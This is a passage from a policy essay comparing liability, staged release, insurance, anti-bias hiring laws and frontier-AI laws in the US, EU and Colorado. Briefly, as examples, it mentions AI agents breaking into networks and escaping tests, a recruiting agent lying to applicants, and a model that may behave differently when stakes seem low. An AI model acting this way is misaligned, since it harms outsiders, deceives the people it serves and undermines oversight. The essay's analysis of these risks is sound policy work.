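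Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind and a requirement to print nutrition facts is the second. They argue that ignorance about a risk is a reason to adopt rules of the second kind, such as duties to test and document a system, because those rules produce the missing evidence. This argument is convincing where the duties cost little to meet. It supports a ban much less, since a system can be safe even if no one has shown that it is.

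### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

A government that doesn't want to set rules in advance can let injured people sue. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, and it can choose the cheapest way of doing so. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, sets out four considerations for choosing between liability and safety regulation:

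- whether companies or public authorities know more about the risk
- whether a company could pay for all the harm it might do
- whether its victims would actually sue
- how much each system costs to run.

Liability costs less to administer than regulation, since courts act only when someone sues, whereas a regulator has to check careful companies along with careless ones. It also works well when companies know their own products best. The other two considerations cause most of the problems with relying on liability for AI, and they affect different concerns.

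Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a model with a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The company could halve that chance by spending $100 million a year. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so the precaution would save society an expected $500 million a year, five times its cost. But the company can't lose more than the $10 billion it has, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year. The precaution would save it an expected $5 million a year, so a company that cares only about its own money will decline to take it.

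Changing the legal standard from strict liability to negligence helps only a little. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If the courts treat the $100 million precaution as reasonable care, a company that takes it avoids liability and saves the full $10 million, which is twice what it would save under strict liability but still only a tenth of what the precaution costs.

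In this example, strict liability would persuade a richer company with at least $200 billion to lose, and Google's parent company is worth far more than that. So liability may work better on the largest developers than the example suggests. But they would still skip some worthwhile precautions, and a small company that obtains a powerful model has far less to lose. And a court judgment after a trillion-dollar disaster would not compensate most of the victims, whoever caused it.

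Suppose a company of the same size sells a biased hiring tool that causes 10,000 people to lose $20,000 each. The company can easily pay the total of $200 million, but the victims may never learn that anyone wronged them. Each applicant sees only their own rejection letter, and the records that would reveal the bias are in the employer's files. If only one victim in a hundred wins compensation, the company pays $2 million for $200 million of harm and has little reason to spend $5 million on fixing the tool.

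Liability falls short in both examples, but regulators can fix the second more easily. A duty to keep records and publish selection rates would help victims discover that they had a claim, and ordinary lawsuits could then provide much of the remedy. Disclosure would not fix the first, because a $10 billion company still could not pay for a trillion-dollar disaster.

Unacceptable goals do not fit either example neatly. The break-in at Hugging Face was a good case for liability because the victim knew about it, the agents all came from one company, and that company could pay damages. An applicant who believes a recruiting agent's lie about night shifts is more like the victim of bias. She may blame the manager, or never find out that the lie was systematic. If she sues, the employer can blame the recruiting company, which can blame whoever trained the model.

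In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell concludes that neither liability nor regulation reduces risk by the right amount on its own. Regulators know too little about each company's risks, and liability deters less when victims do not sue or companies cannot pay. Using both is generally better. For AI, this suggests setting a minimum standard in advance and leaving companies liable for harm they could have prevented by doing more.

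Companies may object to facing both safety standards and liability. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that because courts make mistakes, even a careful company cannot predict what it will have to pay, and some companies will abandon useful products as a result. A safety standard can reduce this uncertainty if complying with it lowers the penalties, and in some situations they would let compliance remove liability altogether. That would be risky for a technology that regulators understand poorly, because a company that had met a badly chosen standard would have no financial reason to go beyond it.

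### Punitive damages

Courts in some countries can award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss and could in principle make up for the victims who never sue. If one victim in a hundred wins a case against the company with the biased hiring tool, awarding each winner $2 million, a hundred times the loss, would bring the company's total bill back to $200 million.

The court would have to know how many victims go unnoticed, which is very hard to find out. If one in twenty won instead of one in a hundred, the same awards would total $1 billion, five times the harm. Large awards would also attract more claims, so the proportion of victims who win would change once courts began to correct for it. The few applicants who sued would become rich while the other victims received nothing.

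Punitive damages don't directly help with the trillion-dollar disaster, because the company would have lost everything before the court added them. But a court could impose them after a smaller accident with the same cause. If a model's break-in did little damage but could easily have been catastrophic, the company would pay for the risk it took as well as the damage.

How well this works depends on how often such accidents happen. If the company in the example had one survivable accident a year, a penalty of about $1 billion each time would make it bear roughly the full expected cost of the disaster. With one every ten years, each penalty would have to be about $10 billion, everything the company owns. The penalties would encourage the right precautions only if the steps that prevent small accidents also prevent large ones. Otherwise, a company might prevent minor break-ins and leave the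 rare catastrophic failure as likely as before.

### Combining tests with liability

Testing a system on a limited group before a full release can change what a company could gain from taking a risk. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) explores this with an economic model in which a developer chooses how novel to make its system. More novel systems are more useful, but their effects on other people are harder to predict.

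Requiring official approval was not enough. A regulator could block systems that did badly in tests, but developers still made their systems too novel because other people bore most of the harm. Full liability solved the problem completely, but liability alone no longer worked when the law capped each payment at the developer's sales revenue. An untested system was then a gamble in which the developer kept the profits if the harm was small and lost no more than its revenue if the harm was huge.

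Adding a compulsory test removed most of the gamble. If the test shows that the harm will be large enough to consume all the developer's revenue, the developer has nothing to gain from selling the system and withdraws it. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore found that compulsory testing combined with limited liability came close to the best possible result, provided testing was cheap, even though the developer did not need permission to release the system.

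They changed this conclusion in a new version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint that other economists have not yet reviewed. The new model allows developers to be more optimistic about harm than the rest of society. Two conditions show what this changes:

The developer releases the system if v > χ × h(developer).

Society gains from the release if v > (N + χ) × h(society).

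Here *v* is the system's value to a user, minus any harm to that user. *h* is the harm that the developer or society expects each additional user to cause each household, and *N* is the number of households. The developer's own exposure, χ, is 1 if it suffers like any other household and 0 if it escapes the harm. With millions of households, the developer's condition is far easier to meet than society's.

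Liability makes the developer pay for the harm to all *N* households, so the two conditions would be identical if the developer and society expected the same harm. But a developer decides based on what it expects to pay. Suppose the system is worth $100 to each user, and society expects each user to cause $150 of harm to other people. A developer that expects only $50 of harm will release the system even under full liability, because it expects to gain more than it pays.

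A regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. But to get the amount of testing right as well, it would have to adjust the tax to each developer's beliefs, and developers could lower their bills by pretending to be more worried than they are. Under the best policy in the new model, if the expected harm is uncertain enough, the regulator first limits the system to a small number of users, then uses what it learns to decide whether to approve a wider release or order the developer to withdraw the system.

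Something close to the first stage already happens voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic gave only restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. They also say that liability still works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two groups largely agree about the risk, and courts can enforce payment. Approval becomes more attractive when harm is hard to trace to a particular model or exceeds what the developer can pay.

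The model's assumptions favour the regulator. It evaluates every outcome using society's beliefs and assumes that developers are never more pessimistic than society. If the regulator overestimates the risk, the same powers would keep useful systems off the market. The paper acknowledges that dominant companies may also shape the rules to their advantage, and that high compliance costs could stifle innovation.

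A limited release is also more informative about some harms than others. It works well for detecting bias, since a few hundred applicants from each group can reveal a ten-point gap. It is much less informative about a disaster that occurs once in a million uses, or about an agent that behaves differently when it has few users and low stakes. It also requires that the developer be able to withdraw the system. In the 2026 model, a release that can't be reversed, such as publishing a system's weights, has no second stage, so the regulator should allow it only if the expected benefits already exceed the expected harm.

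Users of manipulative systems may also fail to notice the damage. People normally pay less for a product they expect to harm them, which gives the developer a reason to improve it. But users who underestimate how a system manipulates them will pay full price. Guerreiro and colleagues find that this separates the developer's interests from society's even further than harm to outsiders does. An unacceptable goal can therefore persist in a product that customers like.

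Rules that apply in advance also have to describe what they cover, and descriptions go out of date. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so the ban did not cover them. A rule can also cover too much. A speed limit, for example, prohibits some safe driving, but it is far easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely. Courts that judge harm afterwards can look at what happened, which is an advantage of liability when it is acceptable to wait for harm to occur.

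### Insurance

Compulsory insurance could address both a company's limited assets and its optimism about risk. If the law required the $10 billion company to carry $200 billion of cover for its potential disaster, a fair premium would be $200 million a year. The $100 million precaution would halve the premium and so pay for itself. The company's opinion of the risk would also matter less, since the insurer would set the premium using its own estimate.

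Companies are unlikely to buy this much insurance voluntarily, because most of the premium would pay for harm that the victims would otherwise bear. Some companies may be unable to buy it at all. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) examines whether insurers make their customers safer. Insurers can inspect a company, charge it more if it is careless, refuse to cover it, or pay for safety research. Some have lobbied for stricter regulation of their customers. But insurance also weakens the customer's reason to be careful, since somebody else will pay for an accident (*moral hazard*). Insurers have also underpriced risks to win business, and some have encouraged customers to comply only on paper or hide information in order to avoid liability. Insurance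 reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh these effects.

Trout concludes that this is most likely for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the customers. Customers can discipline a company by taking their business elsewhere, even if it has no insurer, but outsiders cannot. Company founders also tend to be overconfident about rare disasters. Trout therefore favours requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks. A specialised insurer would cover the few leading developers, who would ideally own it jointly. The law would forbid a developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary, because the developer would still carry the risk.

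Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a firm in this business, although according to the paper the company did not fund the research. The main practical difficulty is setting the price. An insurer can calculate premiums for car accidents from millions of past claims, but there has never been a trillion-dollar AI disaster. Insurers would have to rely on the same tests as regulators, and would be just as uncertain what a clean result means. They would also need enough money to pay claims. An insurer that promised $200 billion but held $20 billion would, like the company it insured, be unable to pay for a large disaster.

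Insurance is less useful against bias in hiring. The company could already afford to compensate the 10,000 rejected applicants. An insurer that expects few of them to sue will also charge a low premium and have little reason to inspect the tool.

### National and international rules

How far a harm spreads also affects which level of government should act. If employers in France use a biased hiring tool, most of the people it rejects will be applying for jobs in France, and French rules can protect them whatever other countries do. A model that can break into computer networks can do so from anywhere, so France cannot protect its hospitals by regulating only models developed in France.

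Guerreiro and colleagues reached the same conclusion with the 2023 version of the economic model. They found that national regulators could achieve the best worldwide result on their own when an AI system harmed only people in the country that used it. Harm that crossed borders generally required cooperation between governments, which is harder to arrange when some of them have aims other than their citizens' welfare.

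*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance* compares nine areas of AI policy using four reasons for countries to cooperate: harm may cross borders, companies may move to wherever the rules are weakest, some governments may lack the expertise to regulate alone, and businesses may benefit from compatible rules. It finds strong benefits from international action on model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management procedures, but lower or mixed benefits for bias mitigation.

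All four reasons apply to tests for dangerous capabilities. A model that is dangerous in one country is also dangerous in others, and few governments have a body like the UK's AI Security Institute. A developer would also rather have its model tested once, to a standard that many countries accept, than repeat the tests in each one.

Bias varies much more from place to place. Casper and colleagues point out that Western discussions of fairness concentrate on race and gender, while India has 22 official languages, more religious conflict and a history of caste. An international test built around American racial categories could pass a hiring tool that rejects people because their surnames indicate a low caste. Countries can still share statistical methods and research, but each has to decide which groups its law protects and what counts as a justification.

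By the same reasoning, some rules about goals would belong at the international level and others at the national level. Agents that escape from a test can attack a company on another continent, so governments have good reason to cooperate on containing them and reporting incidents. Each country can decide for itself how far a recruiting agent may flatter an applicant or play down a job's drawbacks, because different rules would not put other countries at risk.

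## Laws against biased decisions

A hiring tool can treat applicants fairly at one company and unfairly at another that writes its adverts differently. Laws against bias therefore mostly regulate particular uses, such as hiring or lending, and place duties on the companies that use a system as well as its developer. An employer chooses the tool's instructions and holds the records of who applied, while the developer knows what data it learned from. National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* calls this a "downstream" approach, in contrast to state laws aimed at the few companies that build the most advanced models.

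Legislators can let victims sue, require someone to compare results between groups, regulate the training data, or entitle each rejected person to an explanation and a human review.

### Discrimination law and the maker of the tool

Laws written long before AI already cover many biased decisions made with it. Under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, a disparate impact case about race or sex has three steps. The applicant identifies a hiring practice and uses statistics to show that it disadvantages a protected group (the four-fifths rule is a rough first check). The employer may reply that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally good alternative that disadvantaged the group less. Age claims fall under a separate 1967 statute, under which employers need only show that they relied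 on a reasonable factor other than age. Neither statute requires proof of intent in a disparate impact case, so the applicant need not explain how a neural network reached its decision.

These statutes were written for employers, and a court is considering in *Mobley v. Workday* whether they also cover a company that sells hiring software. In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, ruled that Workday was not an employment agency but could be liable as an agent of its customers, because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people over 40 can join if Workday's tools screened them out after September 2020. Workday had told the court that its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in that period, and it objected to the size of the group. Lin replied that a large number of alleged victims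 was not a reason to avoid notifying them.

This kind of certification requires little evidence, and Mobley did not have to prove any disparity to get it. Workday can later ask the court to break up the collective on the ground that each customer sets up the software differently. That would be a serious argument, given how much a language model's bias depends on its instructions. But if the court keeps the collective together, the plaintiffs could use the vendor's combined records to look for a disparity that no single applicant could prove.

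Lawsuits are slow, however. Mobley filed his in 2023. Federal agencies are also less likely to bring cases now, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give disparate impact the lowest enforcement priority. Private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII, because Congress wrote disparate impact into that statute in 1991 and only Congress can remove it.

### New York City's bias audits

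New York City tried to get the statistics without a lawsuit. Under its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, then divides each group's rate by that of the most selected group. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

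The audit does not cover age, so the recruiting agent that rejected applicants over 40 could pass it. This law does not require employers to change a tool that does badly in the audit, although the published figures may help someone sue under another law. Auditors may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and the combined figures can hide a bias at one of them.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to applicants from only 13. These figures don't give a compliance rate, because each employer judges for itself whether the city's rules cover its tool. The rules apply only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides a human's conclusion. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer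 with no report has no such tool, has decided that its managers keep enough discretion, or is breaking the law.

A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller's office found that the city department responsible for enforcing the law had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. When auditors called the city's helpline to make test complaints, 75% of the calls were misdirected. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

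Applicants who never learn that software screened them have no reason to call the helpline, so two complaints are poor evidence that applicants have nothing to complain about. The law relied on employers to admit that it applied to them, and on victims to notice when an employer failed to admit it.

### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act addresses bias earlier, in the training data. It classes systems as high-risk according to their use. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring, school admissions and access to public benefits. Developers of high-risk systems must use training data that is relevant and sufficiently representative, look for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and work to correct them. Checking for racial bias usually requires data on race, which European privacy law tightly restricts, so the act allows developers to process it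 for this purpose under strict safeguards.

The developer must also keep technical documentation and design the system so that it records its operation and a person can oversee it. The deployer must assign that oversight to someone competent, monitor the system, and tell people that it is helping to make decisions about them. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

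These duties are broad, but developers of hiring tools check their own compliance, without the outside auditor that New York requires. The act also has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so "sufficiently representative" will mean little until standards bodies or courts define it. Public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that score borrowers, must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it, but ordinary private employers do not have to.

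These rules do not yet protect job applicants. The duties for hiring and similar uses were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards were late and companies said they could not prepare without them. EU legislators moved the date to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Older laws already provide some protection. The EU's discrimination directives cover neutral-looking rules that disadvantage a protected group, and its data protection law gives people rights against decisions made solely by a machine, including the right to contest them. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

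### Colorado's duty of care

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad law on AI in important decisions. The law required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which covered both unequal treatment and unequal impact (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026). Developers would disclose how they had trained a system and what discrimination it might cause. Deployers would run a risk management programme, carry out impact assessments and notify the people affected. The act itself, *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), also gave developers that followed the listed steps a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning that a court would assume they had been careful unless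 someone proved otherwise.

Colorado's duty of care was unusual because it would have required companies to act on the bias they found, whereas New York requires employers to publish a measure of it. But the Colorado statute did not specify how large a gap between groups a company could leave in place and still meet that duty.

Governor Jared Polis and the technology industry called for revising the bill from the moment he signed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Critics said it would slow innovation and burden small companies most. Legislators could not agree on a new text and postponed the law's start date to June 30, 2026.

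### xAI and the Justice Department go to court

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) reports that the complaint centres on free speech and equal protection. xAI argues that developing an AI model is a form of expression, so a state compels speech when it dictates what the model may produce. It also calls the law's key terms unconstitutionally vague and objects that Colorado is regulating companies in other states.

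The federal government moved to join the suit on April 24, the first time it had sought to join a case against a state AI law. The Justice Department (2026) relies on the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution, which restricts governments, not private companies. The department therefore has to show that Colorado was requiring or allowing companies to discriminate.

The first half of the government's argument concerns disparate impact. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* quotes the complaint's claim that the duty to prevent unequal outcomes "effectively requires developers and deployers to expressly use demographic characteristics" when they build and use a model.

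Whether that is true depends on how a company closes a gap. Suppose a CV-scoring program passes 30% of younger applicants and 18% of older ones, and its developer finds that it marks people down for an early graduation date. Deleting that feature narrows the gap. The developer looked at age to find the fault, but the program scores everyone by the same rule, regardless of age. Now suppose every remaining feature predicts good work but there is still a gap. The developer could close it only by accepting lower scores from older applicants or by giving up some accuracy. If the groups were racial, separate passing scores would be the kind of treatment the Justice Department objects to. The 2024 act required reasonable care, not equal results, so a court could have read it as requiring only the first kind of repair, but no court has ruled on this.

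The Justice Department's second argument concerns an exemption for systems whose sole purpose was to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The department reads this as permission to discriminate deliberately. This is the more direct of the two arguments, because Colorado's law did favour one kind of aim. However, the exemption applied only to a state act, and federal civil rights law would still have applied to a company that chose employees by race.

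Almost at once, all sides asked to pause the case because legislators might soon replace the law, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) granted the pause on April 27. Under the order, Colorado's attorney general may not open an investigation or bring a case over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session. Its wording is not limited to xAI, so it protects every company, although Cooper and colleagues describe the agreement as protecting xAI.

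### The replacement of May 2026

Polis signed Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* on May 14, 2026, replacing the old law before it took effect. The new law drops the old law's duty of care, impact assessments and risk management programme. It applies from January 1, 2027 to tools that "materially influence" decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits.

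A developer must tell deployers what its tool is for, what categories of data it was trained on, where it is known to fail, and how to review its output. A deployer must notify people that it uses such a tool, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it in plain language, describe the tool's role, and tell the person how to request more information, including the names of the tool and its developer. The person can have wrong facts corrected, but not a score or a prediction, and can also ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the tool, must look at the underlying evidence, and must not default to the tool's output.

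Mondaq (2026) describes human review as new to Colorado, but Consumer Reports' *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill* listed a right to appeal among the 2024 law's protections. The definition of a proper review is useful in either case. Wilson and colleagues found that people often follow a biased system's recommendations, so a reviewer who glances at the score and agrees adds very little.

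Discrimination now appears mainly in the act's provisions on lawsuits under existing law. A court must divide fault between developer and deployer according to each one's share in the violation. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as intended, and neither company can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other. In a case like Mobley's, a Colorado court would have a rule for deciding whether the developer is liable, a question Judge Lin had to work out from the idea of an agent.

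Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and companies normally get 60 days to fix a violation first. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, according to Mondaq. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of one extra employee.

### What Colorado gained and lost

| | Colorado, 2024 act | Colorado, 2026 act | New York City | EU AI Act |
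|---|---|---|---|---|
| New duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None | None | Developer must look for and reduce bias in data |
| Assessment of the tool | Impact assessment by deployer | None | Yearly outside audit by sex and race | Developer's own checks; rights assessment by some deployers |
| Notice that a tool is in use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of a bad result | Yes | Within 30 days | No | On request |
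| Human review | On appeal | Where commercially reasonable | No | Oversight while the system is in use |
| Applies to hiring from | Never took effect | January 2027 | July 2023 | December 2027 |

The best argument for the 2024 act is that bias is a pattern across many decisions, which individual rights do not reveal. Suppose a tool denies interviews to 38 older applicants who would have received them at the younger group's rate. Under the new law, each of them gets an explanation. If one in ten asks for a review and every reviewer corrects the result, about 34 still miss out. Every explanation could accurately cite a lack of recent training without anyone noticing how often that reason counts against people over 40. The 2024 act would have required the employer to look for such a gap between age groups before anyone complained.

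One argument for the replacement is that the old duty was vague. A company can know whether it sent a notice within 30 days, but it can't know in advance whether a jury or a regulator will call its care reasonable. Impact assessments would also have told small employers little, since they receive too few applications to detect most gaps. A rejected applicant probably cares more about having a person reread her file than about a risk management document she will never see. Existing discrimination law still applies in full, and the new notices make it easier to use because a victim learns from them that software was involved and whom she might sue.

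The replacement also greatly weakens the Justice Department's equal protection argument, since a duty to explain a decision does not push anyone to change its outcome. It weakens xAI's free speech argument less, because a compulsory notice is still compelled speech. But American courts generally allow compulsory disclosures that are purely factual, and a statement that a ranking tool placed someone low is clearly factual.

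Colorado gave up the only provision that made someone responsible for counting how many people from each group are selected. The legislature could have dropped the duty of care and still required large deployers to calculate selection rates and keep them on file. Instead, employers must keep for three years the records needed to show that they followed the act, and these need not include anyone's race, sex or age.

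### How much a tool has to matter

The new act applies only when a tool "materially influences" a decision. The statute defines this to mean that the tool's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. New York's experience shows the risk of making it easy for employers to decide that their own tool falls outside the law.

Colorado's attorney general proposed rules in August 2026 and revised them on October 6. The main change for employers, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), is that the rules presume a tool influenced a decision if a manager saw the tool's score or ranking and the decision matches it. The employer has to prove otherwise, and interviewing every candidate as well would not remove the presumption.

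Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that some witnesses at the October 26 hearing argued that a matching result proves nothing. They are right that a match is weak evidence. If a tool and a manager each independently reject 80% of applicants, they will still agree 68% of the time. But the employer knows how its managers work and the applicant doesn't, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the employer. An employer can also easily avoid the presumption by having managers decide before they see the score.

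Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for a narrower presumption, at least twelve months to comply after publication of the final rules, and an estimate of what the rules would cost. The attorney general had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw points out that this does not bind the attorney general later. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other consumer groups jointly asked for stronger rules.

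The attorney general's department adopted final rules in late November, and industry did not get the extra year it wanted. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) reports that a tool may count as a material influence if the decision-maker reviews its output, if it filters or narrows what the decision-maker sees, or if it decides without meaningful human involvement. An employer that uses a tool to rank several hundred CVs and interviews mostly from the top is therefore probably covered, even if a manager makes the final choice. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that the rules also cover existing loans and specify when a company may refuse human review.

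California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*) but cover less. Taft's *Reminder* (2026) explains that they apply only to technology that fully or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't cover an employer if a person with authority to change the result understands the output and weighs it against other information. An employer whose manager reviews a ranking tool's output in this way would thus have duties in Colorado but perhaps none in California. Where California's rules apply, they are stronger than Colorado's in one respect, because people can usually opt out of the automated decision.

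Colorado's law may be in force for some time before anyone can enforce it. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction, but might not ask. If it does and the court rules on March 1, 2027, the attorney general could never penalise a violation from before March 16. If xAI files nothing, the order pausing enforcement sets no end date. The order does not stop applicants from suing under Colorado's older discrimination law in the meantime.

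### When fairness rules are called the bias

The dispute in Colorado is partly about what "bias" means. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Its main example of bias is diversity, equity and inclusion, and it cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. The order does not regulate private hiring.

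Ideological slant is a real fault in a model that millions of people consult, but a slanted answer about history does not deny anyone a job or a loan, as a biased decision can. Slant is also harder to measure than bias in hiring. An auditor can count how many applicants over 40 got an interview, but people who disagree about politics will also disagree about which answers are neutral.

In Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, Trump extended the complaint to fairness laws. He claimed that Colorado's 2024 act forced models "to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The order set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the administration needs courts to strike these laws down or Congress to override them.

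The accusation assumes that a model's results were true before anyone adjusted them. A CV-scoring program trained on past hiring at best correctly predicts whom the managers would have chosen. If those managers preferred younger people, a correction could bring the scores closer to applicants' real ability. The accusation is stronger where the data is sound and groups really differ in the outcome. Making results equal across groups can then make the model less accurate, for the same reason that COMPAS could not have both equal error rates and equal predictive value.

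Tests by Gao and colleagues and by Karvonen and Marks also provide some evidence that some models now favour Black and female candidates. Neither study shows that a fairness law was responsible, and Colorado's had not taken effect. But an employer who used such a model could be discriminating against White or male applicants, which Title VII also forbids. An auditor would find this preference with the same matched CVs that reveal a preference for White names, and could fix it without first settling which side is right about the word.

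## Laws that address dangerous capabilities

Laws on dangerous capabilities place most of their duties on the company that trained the model, and many of those duties apply before release. Colorado's new law can rely on employers to give notice and offer human review because the attorney general can find, investigate and fine them. Laws on dangerous capabilities can't rely on users in the same way, because a criminal who uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network will not follow such rules.

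### Why rules for each industry leave a gap

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued for such laws before any American state had one. Its 24 authors included academics, think-tank researchers, and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that the rules might cover. The paper defines a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Because the definition requires only that a model could have such abilities, many of the duties the paper proposes apply before anyone knows whether it does.

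The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" describes three problems. The first, the *unexpected capabilities problem*, is that a developer may not know what its model can do. A model's overall performance improves fairly smoothly with more computing power, but particular skills sometimes appear suddenly (researchers dispute how often), and nobody can test for every skill. Users also add abilities after release by retraining the model, connecting it to other software or finding better prompts. For example, telling a model to think step by step can improve its problem-solving.

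The *deployment safety problem* is that a developer cannot reliably prevent misuse. People keep finding ways around a model's refusals, and the developer often cannot see the context that makes a request harmful. For example, editing a photograph of someone may be harassment if that person did not agree to it.

The *proliferation problem* is that models spread. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than build it. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites.

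Existing rules mostly covered AI in sensitive settings such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure. These rules can miss people who use AI to attack hospitals or banks. Anderljung and colleagues leave narrow systems out of their proposal, even dangerous ones. One drug-discovery program, for example, identified more than 40,000 candidate poisons when researchers set it to look for them. But someone who builds a system to find poisons knows what it is for, so the law can hold them responsible more easily than it can the developer of a general-purpose model.

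### From standards to licences

Anderljung and colleagues propose three building blocks for regulation. First, experts, companies and the public would develop safety standards. These would require developers to test for dangerous capabilities, let outsiders examine the model, base the release decision on the results, and reassess the model as new information appears. Second, governments would need to know what developers are doing, through compulsory disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers. The third building block is a way to make companies comply with the standards.

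Voluntary certification is the mildest way to secure compliance and, according to the paper, is insufficient for frontier models. A supervisory authority could go further by demanding information, inspecting sites and fining companies. But it would mostly punish failures after they happened, whereas a licence stops a company from acting until it has shown that it meets the standard.

A licence to release a model would resemble the approval that a drug needs before sale. A licence to develop one would apply earlier, like the American rules for laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins. The argument for starting earlier is that thieves can steal a model before release, and that its developer may already be using it internally. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* goes further and proposes that governments decide which systems are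 too risky to build.

Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing would be too burdensome for the models of 2023. They would reserve it for activities where evidence suggests a risk of large-scale harm and milder rules look inadequate. A government would also need good tests and expert staff first, because a regulator that understands less than the companies it regulates may serve their interests. So far, legislators have mostly adopted the visibility measures and have not adopted licensing.

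### Who the laws cover

Four laws now directly regulate the most capable models. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" since August 2025. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, although Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that some duties don't begin until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one template.

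All four use a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which duties apply. Engineers often estimate a model's training computation by multiplying its number of weights by the number of tokens in its training text, then by six. A model with 1 trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the states' threshold of 10²⁶. A model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which exceeds only the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

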